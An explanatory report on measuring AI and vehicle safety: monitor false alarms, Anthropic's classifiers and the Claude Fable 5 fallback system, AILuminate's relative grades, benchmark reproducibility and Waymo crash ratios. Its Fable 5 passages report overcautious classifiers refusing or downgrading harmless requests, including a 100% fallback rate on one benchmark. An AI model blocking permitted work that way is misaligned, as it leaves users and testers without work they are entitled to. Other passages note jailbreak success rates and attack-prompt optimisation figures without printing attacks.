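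In another of their examples, a monitor rejects unsafe landing sites for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous because there may be no other, and the safety gain was sometimes negative. Similarly, a monitor that cuts off a language model's correct advice to someone who has taken the wrong dose of a medicine could harm that person, not just inconvenience them.

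Stopping an answer early also saves computing, a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks. In Sadhuka and colleagues' test on MATH, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The saving may justify the lost accuracy in a low-stakes bulk task, but may not for a student who wants the right answer.

### False refusals by deployed classifiers

The experiments above used false alarm targets that are too high for any popular chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor with 5% false alarms and 95% detection would stop 950 harmful conversations per million and 49,950 harmless ones. A deployed monitor needs a false alarm rate well below 1%, and Schirmer and colleagues report no tests in that range. Calibration would be feasible, since safe answers are easy to collect. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 safe answers under conformal risk control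 and at least 2,302 under the stricter method.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals on live traffic were not significantly higher than without them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also by Anthropic researchers, puts the first version's refusals on live traffic at 0.38% and its extra computing at 23%, and describes both as limits on deployment. A rate of 0.38% comes to 3,800 refusals per million requests, though it may be too small to show up as significant in a modest sample.

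In the newer system, described in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a small probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. The refusal rate is much lower than in the earlier system, and the extra computing is about 1%. A false alarm by the probe only triggers a second check. If, for illustration, the probe flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the stronger classifier wrongly blocked 2% of those, the system would refuse 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Schirmer and colleagues suggest further checks after an alarm as future work for their own monitor.

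Anthropic chose a different balance for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it instead. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how developers can detect a block and hand the request to Claude Opus 4.8, including when the answer is being streamed. This fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so it can justify a more sensitive threshold.

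The threshold was sensitive enough to draw criticism. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the safeguards "overeager" and said they put avoiding missed detections ahead of precision. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. People whose work resembles that benchmark could therefore see frequent fallbacks even if the average rate over all traffic is low.

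In August 2026 Anthropic retuned the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, with the largest benefit for everyday questions such as how to read a lab result. The effect on users depends on the old fallback rate. An 85% cut would reduce a 2% rate to 0.3%, and a 10% rate to 1.5%. The figure also includes justified fallbacks, so evaluating the change requires measuring how many dangerous requests the new version still catches.

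For Fable 5.1, which was more capable in cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately kept a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. These classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The classifiers run on every request to the Fable models, up to and including Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says it is still working to make them more precise.

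## Safety grades that compare a chatbot with a reference model

A monitor scores one answer at a time, whereas AILuminate grades a whole chatbot, from Poor to Excellent, which is more useful to somebody choosing one for a company. AILuminate is a benchmark (a standard test) run by MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. Most of its grades depend on the chatbot's rate of unacceptable answers divided by that of a reference system. The thresholds are fixed ratios, but the reference system changes as small open models improve, so an unchanged chatbot can receive a different grade later.

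### From prompt to score

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a benchmark that covers 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings.

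A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. An answer may describe a violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it includes a disclaimer and is a violation if it doesn't, whether or not the advice is accurate.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, which MLCommons bought from three suppliers and keeps hidden. Developers can use a practice set of the same size, drawn from the same pool. Some prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user who asks outright, and others add a simple deception, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. That omission matters because, in a side study, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five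 rounds of optimisation.

The chatbot answers each prompt once, and several language models jointly classify the answer as violating or not. MLCommons trained some of these evaluators on answers that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. It combined the evaluators' classifications to miss as few violations as possible, and people check a sample. MLCommons also keeps the evaluators secret, because a developer who had them could use them to filter the chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot weren't perfectly safe.

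The score is a proportion, and the grade usually depends on a comparison of two such proportions:

$$S=\frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\times 100\%,\qquad S^*=\frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

To find the reference rate, MLCommons takes the "accessible" models, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It picks the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher of their rates. It does this for the overall grade and for each hazard.

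The table gives the boundaries, with the number of violations in 12,000 answers that each grade would allow at two hypothetical reference rates.

| Grade | Condition | Violations if the reference rate is 1.0% | Violations if the reference rate is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | $S\le 0.1\%$ | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | $S^*\le 0.5$ | 13–60 | 13–36 |
| Good | $0.5<S^*<1.5$ | 61–179 | 37–107 |
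| Fair | $1.5\le S^*<3$ | 180–359 | 108–215 |
| Poor | $S^*\ge 3$ | 360 or more | 216 or more |

Excellent is the only grade that doesn't depend on the reference. Within a single hazard it allows one violation in 1,000.

### Grades and real reference rates

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems, nearly all released in 2024 and since replaced by newer models. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Mistral Large is graded Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output, which is why MLCommons treats a system as new after any change to its configuration.

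Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b is among the four rated Very Good, so its rate is at most half the reference rate. The reference rate is the second-lowest among accessible models, so Gemma must be the accessible model with the lowest rate. If MLCommons had used Gemma as its reference, a system at the present reference rate would have a ratio of at least 2 and a grade of Fair instead of Good.

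The detailed reports give the grade boundaries for each hazard as percentages, so a reader can calculate the reference rate from them. The next table gives the reference rates for five hazards, calculated from MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* and *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a Chinese demonstration version.

| Hazard | English reference rate | Very Good up to | Good up to | Chinese reference rate | Very Good up to | Good up to |
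|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 11.3% | 33.8% | 45.6% | 22.8% | 68.4% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 12.2% | 36.6% | 59.7% | 29.8% | 89.5% |
| Intellectual property | 18.1% | 9.1% | 27.2% | 43.0% | 21.5% | 64.5% |
| Defamation | 17.9% | 9.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Hate | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 49.4% |

These rates are far higher than most readers would guess from the word "Good". The prompts are designed to provoke violations and the evaluator overcounts them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see a harmful answer. Still, on the Chinese scale, a chatbot could violate the standard on 89% of weapons prompts and be graded Good in that category. In nine of the 12 Chinese categories, three times the reference rate is more than 100%, so no chatbot can be graded Poor. The Chinese version is an unfinished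 demonstration with anonymous results, and MLCommons may well change the scale before an official release, but any reference rate above a third would cause the same problem.

Grades are also hard to compare across languages. On the French test, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Gemma 2 9b as Good and Mistral Large with its filter as Very Good, the reverse of their English grades. Gemma may be less safe in French, or the French reference may be stricter, and the grades alone can't show which explanation is right.

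A developer can also avoid a bad grade by prohibiting testing or asking MLCommons to omit the results. The French page lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met the criteria for inclusion but were left out for one of these reasons.

### An unchanged chatbot with a lower grade

Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 0.45% of prompts, or 54 out of 12,000. If the reference rate is 1.0%, then $S^*=0.45$ and the chatbot is Very Good. Now two developers release safer small models, and the next version of the benchmark has a reference rate of 0.6%. The same 54 violations give

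$$S^*=\frac{0.45}{0.6}=0.75,$$

and the chatbot is only Good. Its answers are exactly as safe as before. If the reference rate fell to 0.3%, the chatbot would be Fair, and at 0.15% it would be Poor.

If the prompts and evaluator stay the same, adding models to the accessible group can lower the reference rate but can't raise it, because the second-lowest rate in a group can't rise when the group grows. MLCommons wants this tightening, and Ghosh and colleagues expect it to raise the standard over time. It causes trouble when an action depends on the grade. A contract that requires a chatbot to "remain Very Good" would oblige its operator to withdraw it if its grade fell because an unrelated company released a better small model.

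A real decline could also go undetected under the contract. If the chatbot's rate rose from 0.45% to 0.9% while a new language or set of prompts came with a reference rate of 2%, the chatbot would still be graded Very Good, even though users would receive twice as many violating answers to the same requests.

### Errors near a boundary

With the reference model at 1.0%, the expected counts in a test of 12,000 prompts are 54 for the chatbot and 120 for the reference. The chatbot's ratio is therefore 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.62 from the formula for the ratio of two rare-event counts. The boundary at 0.5 is well inside that interval. If MLCommons drew fresh prompts for both systems, the chatbot would have about one chance in four of being graded Good instead of Very Good. It would take about 110,000 prompts to bring the whole interval below 0.5. These estimates treat the counts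 as independent, but both systems answer the same prompts, so some of the random variation probably cancels.

Ghosh and colleagues believe that evaluator error is larger than any other source of error they have observed. Let $p$ be a system's true violation rate, $m$ the share of violations that the evaluator misses, and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

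$$q=p(1-m)+(1-p)f.$$

MLCommons tuned its evaluator to miss few violations, so the false-flag rate $f$ is high. False flags add almost the same amount to the chatbot's violation rate and the reference rate, which pulls the ratio between them towards 1. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference rate has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. Their argument holds for errors that multiply both rates by the same factor, as misses roughly do, but not for false flags.

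The table shows how strong the pull can be in a hypothetical case where the true reference rate is 1% and the evaluator flags every unacceptable answer and 1% of acceptable ones. The measured reference rate is then 1.99%.

| True rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 1.00% | 0.503 | Good |
| 0.45% | Very Good | 1.45% | 0.73 | Good |
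| 1.6% | Fair | 2.58% | 1.30 | Good |
| 3.2% | Poor | 4.17% | 2.09 | Fair |

An evaluator that flags too many answers is cautious under an absolute threshold, but under a relative grade it makes unsafe systems look better than they are. It may also keep a flawless chatbot from earning the top grade. In this example, false flags on 0.1% of acceptable answers would push the 0.45% chatbot to the edge of Good, and at any higher rate no chatbot could earn Excellent.

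Four systems reached Very Good, so the real evaluator can't be as bad, relative to its reference, as the one in the table. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues say that a result's error band can span more than one grade and widens as systems get worse. A label that showed the band would be less tidy than a single word but more accurate.

### The case for relative grading

MLCommons wanted a single grade that a non-specialist could use to decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Raw violation rates are poorly suited to this because a 10% rate on prompts written to provoke violations may be excellent or terrible, depending on how hard the prompts are. Comparing the chatbot with a known system on the same prompts makes its rate easier to interpret and partly corrects for unusually hard prompts.

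Using accessible models as the standard also shows that it can be met. At least two small open models are Good or better by definition, so a large company can't easily claim that the technology doesn't exist. The scale becomes stricter as those models improve, without a committee having to agree on new percentages.

These are good reasons to publish a ratio, but they don't show that a particular ratio is safe enough. The MLCommons FAQ describes Good as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one. A comparison with other chatbots can support the claim that a level is competitive, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which doesn't depend on the quality of the second-best small model.

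The overall grade also gives every violation equal weight, so unqualified advice about a pension fund counts as much as help with a nerve agent. A cautious buyer would therefore set conditions on the separate hazard grades instead.

MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could score well by refusing everything, but considers such a system an outlier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses this problem by measuring whether models answer harmless requests as well as whether they refuse harmful ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used.

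Fixed cut-offs are the obvious alternative to a moving reference. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives models an A for 80 points or more out of 100, a B for 65 to 79, a C for 50 to 64 and a D below that. A rival's progress can't change a model's grade on this scale, but the boundaries are just as sharp. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale scored exactly 65, so one point fewer would have lowered its grade from a B to a C. The grade also still depends on how the tester runs the test.

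### When the test settings decide the verdict

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how much those settings matter. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. These were TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate) and XSTest (needless refusals). They did not test AILuminate. Each model answered the same 292 to 295 questions per benchmark in every run, so differences between runs came from the settings, not the choice of questions.

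Four settings varied:

- the wording around the question, with four templates;
- the randomness of the model's output, with three levels;
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five);
- the scoring method, which either reads an answer out of the model's text or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options.

Probability scoring works with only one level of randomness, so it has 12 configurations. Text scoring has 36, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs can use only the 12 probability-scoring configurations. Across three models and five benchmarks, the grid has 612 cells.

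To express the effect on a pass/fail rule, Li and colleagues define the compliance flip rate. Suppose a share $p_\theta$ of $n$ configurations puts a model at or above a pass mark $\theta$. There are $np_\theta\times n(1-p_\theta)$ pairs made up of one pass and one fail, out of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in all. The share of pairs that disagree is therefore

$$\text{CFR}_\theta=\frac{2n}{n-1}\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta).$$

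It is zero when every configuration gives the same verdict. With 48 configurations its maximum is 51.1%, when 24 pass and 24 fail.

Mistral reached that maximum on TruthfulQA with a pass mark of 0.5. Qwen came close on BBQ with a pass mark of 0.7, at 49.6% (a split of 20 to 28). In both cases, two testers who picked configurations at random from the grid would disagree about half the time on whether the model passed.

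These are the worst cases, and the flip rate depends heavily on the pass threshold. Mistral's flip rate on ToxiGen was 0% at a threshold of 0.5, 4.2% at 0.6, 25.4% at 0.7 and 47.9% at 0.8. Its average score there was 0.798, so the highest threshold was near the middle of its scores. Li and colleagues note that a threshold at a model's median score produces a flip rate near 51% on almost any benchmark. A high flip rate therefore means that the threshold is too close to the model's scores for the test to show reliably whether the model passes, and a different threshold may fix this.

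Comparisons between models were also unstable. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations that favoured each model and divided the smaller count by the total. For the least stable pair, this share was 47.9% on TruthfulQA, 43.8% on BBQ, 35.4% on ToxiGen, 29.2% on XSTest and 25% on CrowS-Pairs. On XSTest, a tester could produce all six possible rankings of the three models by changing the settings. Without the more unusual settings, five of the six were still possible.

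Part of this instability arises because reading an answer from text and comparing probabilities measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the largest disagreement fell from 47.9% to 36.1% with text scoring alone and to zero with probability scoring alone. An organisation that fixed the scoring method would remove much of the instability on TruthfulQA, but not on ToxiGen or XSTest.

The models are also small, and Li and colleagues ran them in a compressed format meant for consumer hardware. When they tried larger models from the Qwen and Yi families on a few configurations, the spread nearly vanished on ToxiGen and XSTest. It remained on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where Qwen's scores still varied by 0.631 and 0.462, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grid doesn't directly measure the leading models of late 2026, but larger models don't remove the problem on every benchmark.

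### What a report must state

To reproduce a verdict from a relative grading scheme, a second tester needs the system, the prompts, the way the first tester presented them, the scoring method, the reference rate and the decision rule. A tester missing any of these could honestly reach a different verdict. The evidence for each comes from AILuminate and SafetyRepro.

| The report should state | What can happen otherwise |
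|---|---|
| The exact system: weights, numerical precision, system prompt, filters, randomness settings, software version and region | A filter moved Mistral Large from Fair to Good. Changing only the precision moved one of Yi's scores by 20.7 percentage points. |
| The prompts: version, language, number and method of selection | Gemma 2 9b was Very Good in English and Good in French. |
| The template and any worked examples | Together with the other settings, they moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score between 0.140 and 0.693. |
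| The scoring method, the evaluator's version and both of its error rates | False flags pull every ratio towards 1. |
| The testing software and its exact version | Li and colleagues fixed eight bugs in their own code, and one score moved by 0.51. |
| The reference system, its violation count and the date of its test | A chatbot with a 0.45% violation rate can be Very Good or Good. |
| The boundaries, the treatment of ties and the treatment of uncertainty | A ratio of exactly 0.5, or an interval that spans 0.5, has no agreed grade. |

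The most useful addition to any grade would be the number of violations and the total number of answers for both the chatbot and the reference system. With these counts, but not with the grade alone, a reader can recompute the ratio, put an approximate interval around it, and work out what the grade would be against a newer reference.

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card that mostly covers settings. It would also report the lowest, average and highest scores over a stated range of configurations, the flip rate at a pass mark set by someone else, and a list of what the tester did not vary. They admit that a company could choose a flattering range, so a version fit for regulation would need an outside authority to control that choice.

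Listing the settings isn't always enough to make a score reproducible. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three popular testing packages with nominally identical settings. Its TruthfulQA scores were 0.460, 0.617 and 0.677. On BBQ, which only two of the packages offered, it scored 0.910 and 0.683. Each package's code presents and scores the answer options differently, and each package drew its own sample of 300 questions. A report has to identify the code, and preferably the individual questions, for others to have much chance of matching its result.

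AILuminate avoids many of these problems because MLCommons runs the official test itself, with one set of prompts and one evaluator. However, no outsider can repeat the test, and even the developer never sees which answers failed. This secrecy is a reasonable defence against gaming, but it means only MLCommons or someone it trusts can check the grade. An independent auditor with access to the hidden prompts could rerun a sample of the tests and publish how often the grades changed.

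### Quoting grades and relying on them

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let companies quote only official results that MLCommons has published. A company that states its top-level grade must give the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system tested, the date it retrieved the result, and a trademark notice. It may compare the grade only with official grades from the same benchmark, version and language. It may combine grades into a composite if it cites each one and explains the method, but it can't call the result official.

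Ghosh and colleagues add that an advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. Companies must also mark results from retired versions as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. Violations can lead to a permanent ban from the benchmark.

These rules prevent the most misleading comparisons, but they don't require a company to mention the violation rate, the reference rate or the error band. The guidelines also forbid anyone to publish results from the practice test. This ban presumably stops companies from advertising their most favorable practice results, but it also stops independent researchers from publishing practice results that cast doubt on an official grade.

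The benchmark has added more languages than versions. In May 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced new grades, the Chinese trial and a partnership with the Indian industry body NASSCOM on a Hindi test. Its list of questions refers to version 1.1, but in June 2026 the benchmark page still described the safety test as version 1.0. That page also lists a draft test that measures how far a system's safety falls under jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards).

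MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme in February 2026, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, among others. One of its aims is to create an "AILuminate Risk Label" that would turn benchmark results into a simple indicator for company boards and purchasing departments. The label was still only planned at the time of the announcement, but MLCommons already encouraged organisations to refer to AILuminate's benchmarks and risk labels when assessing vendors.

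MLCommons names no law or purchasing rule that makes a grade compulsory, so for now buyers decide what consequences a low grade has. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets procedural requirements but does not specify the measurements, which MLCommons hopes to provide. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, does not mention AILuminate.

MLCommons argues for such standards by citing car safety ratings, under which five-star cars went from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86% over several decades. Relative grades could not show similar progress in chatbots. If every chatbot, including the reference models, halved its violation rate, all the ratios and every grade below Excellent would stay the same. A purchaser who wants to reward such progress, or to stop using a chatbot that gets worse, should base the contract on the violation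 rate on a named version of the test and use the grade only to compare vendors.

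## Crash rates of driverless taxis compared with human drivers

AILuminate's reference rate can fall whenever someone releases a safer small model. Driverless taxis are compared with people driving on the same streets, which is a steadier reference, and crashes are easier to count than bad answers. Waymo regularly publishes its crash rate divided by that of human drivers, which is about as good as a safety ratio gets. Yet California did not refer to any crash rate when it halted another company's driverless taxi fleet in October 2023.

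### How Waymo builds the ratio

The calculation needs only crashes and miles for each side:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{x_W/E_W}{x_H/E_H}$$

where $x_W$ and $x_H$ count the Waymo and human-driven vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind, and $E_W$ and $E_H$ are the miles driven. A ratio of 0.2 means 80% fewer crashes per mile.

A driverless taxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, rather than the number of crashes, as Waymo explains on its safety page. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so comparing its rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look 1.8 times as dangerous relative to humans as it is. This mistake is easy to make because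 summaries usually give the lower figure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, puts the human baseline at 2.1 crashes per million miles.

Waymo limits the human data to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the areas where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be denser and riskier. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for those not reported to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate.

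By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, which makes little difference here.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
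| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |

Waymo's crash reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. But the counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, for which Waymo's reduction is only 48%. A separate study, described by Streetsblog USA (2026), found that Waymo's taxis ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so the taxi was probably the car in front in most of the 88. A halt rule based on all crashes would therefore depend partly on how well other people brake.

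### An independent count and its confidence interval

That separate study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers cleaned up the crash reports that companies filed with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless taxis accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

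TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the two rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. The human drivers covered 222 billion miles, which implies about 901,000 crashed vehicles. The ratio and the standard deviation of its logarithm are

$$\frac{1.28}{4.06}=0.315,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{64}+\frac{1}{901{,}000}}=0.125,$$

and the 95% interval is

$$0.315\times e^{\pm 1.96\times 0.125}\approx 0.25\text{ to }0.40,$$

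or 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64. With a thousandth of the human data the interval would barely widen, so a bigger human sample is no substitute for more driverless miles.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. If stricter reviewers had judged 96 of Waymo's crashes reportable instead of 64, the ratio would have been 0.47, well outside the interval. Waymo's crash rate would still have been lower than that of human drivers, but a halt rule with a threshold of 0.45 would have triggered because of how reviewers read the crash narratives.

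### What moves the ratio

City matters a great deal, and the two analyses disagree about which city is best.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Ratio (Waymo, injuries) | Ratio (IIHS, police-reportable crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 | 1.04 |
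| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 | – |

Waymo's taxis have nearly the same injury-crash rate in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, but the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is almost three times as high in Los Angeles because the human benchmark there is much lower. San Francisco has Waymo's best ratio for injuries but a rather poor one in the IIHS study. The studies cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the small gap between Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco.

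The Austin figure of 1.04 comes from a small sample. A rule that suspended service in any city where the ratio exceeded 1 would have stopped Waymo there. Waymo's later figures for Austin put injuries 84% below the benchmark over 21 million miles, which suggests that the halt would have been a false alarm.

The human benchmark can change too. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark was 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in its figures to December 2025 and 6.71 six months later. The drop probably came from Waymo's taxis spreading into quieter parts of the Bay Area, which shifted the benchmark's weighting toward those areas, rather than from people there driving 10% more safely.

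The ratio also depends on the severity of the crashes counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes but 55% fewer police-reported crashes. These are ratios of 0.20 and 0.45 for the same taxis over the same miles.

Part of that gap may come from reporting. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while driverless companies have strong reasons to report everything. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and its reduction relative to that benchmark would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those ratios probably understate its advantage. Until the reporting rules were amended in 2025, companies also had to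 log even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, so a raw count that spans the amendment would fall even if driving stayed the same.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, a standard that a Streetsblog headline called far too low. Waymo has compared its software in simulations with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a partial test of how much the choice of drivers matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, so newer cars evidently explain little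 of the difference.

Critics also object that the taxis use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study included no freeway driving, and that driverless taxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. The objection about empty taxis is weaker than it seems, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, the same as for injuries. The lack of freeway driving does limit how far the result applies. Waymo now has some freeway miles but leaves them out of the comparison. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so a company that added freeway miles to its own total without adjusting the human benchmark would get a better ratio without driving any more safely.

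### A doubling that the published ratio would hide

Waymo's ratio pools all driverless miles to date, across every software version. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate, the next 25 million miles would bring about 34 injury crashes instead of 17. Waymo would drive those miles in about six weeks at the pace it reported in early 2026, over 4 million miles a week. The published reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, a change few readers would notice. A control chart on recent miles would very likely detect the increase, because 34 crashes is four standard deviations above the usual 17.

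Comparing recent miles with human drivers wouldn't help much either, because the ratio for those miles after the doubling would be 0.36, still far below 1. Waymo's injury-crash rate could rise more than fivefold from its level before the doubling without reaching the human benchmark, so a rule that halts a fleet only when it becomes worse than human drivers would allow a large deterioration in a safe fleet. The fleet's own recent record is a better baseline for detecting faults, with the human rate as a backstop.

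Waymo evaluates each new version of its system before release, using a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk). It later uses crash data to check that process, but it doesn't use the published ratio to decide whether its taxis are safe enough.

### How long rare harms take to measure

Injury crashes are frequent enough to monitor by the month. Deaths are not. Setting the chance of an event-free run, $e^{-rE}$, to 5% gives the death-free miles $E$ that a fleet needs to rule out a human death rate of $r$ per mile:

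$$E=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r}=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. At the time, this seemed close to a proof that road testing could never settle the question.

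The table applies the same formula to less severe outcomes, using Waymo's human benchmarks.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

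At the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was less than 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. If Waymo kept up its pace, it passed that figure in July and had driven roughly 360 million miles by early December.

Waymo may still not have met the test, which allows no deaths. It doesn't publish fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result, but its three crashes in the most serious category could include deaths. One death would raise the mileage needed to about 435 million, and three would raise it to 711 million. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets because it covers every kind of road, and it changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would put the mileage needed with no deaths between 214 and 272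 million.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers could also fail the test. With half their death rate per mile, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

Deaths are an even worse basis for a halt rule. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet that matched the national death rate would average 2.3 deaths a year. A rule that halted the fleet at six deaths in a year would halt it falsely in about 3% of years. If the fleet became twice as deadly, the rule would halt it within the year only 30% of the time.

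Serious injuries accumulate faster, but waiting for police reports adds a further delay in detecting them. Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes stayed at three from December 2025 to June 2026, while its cars drove another 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes. That is encouraging, but the count may rise because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown until it obtains one.

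### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in the city, and she fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit on October 24. The first of the two grounds in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) was that the vehicles were not safe for public operation. As evidence, the DMV cited the attempt to pull over, which suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. It did not cite the initial collision as a failure.

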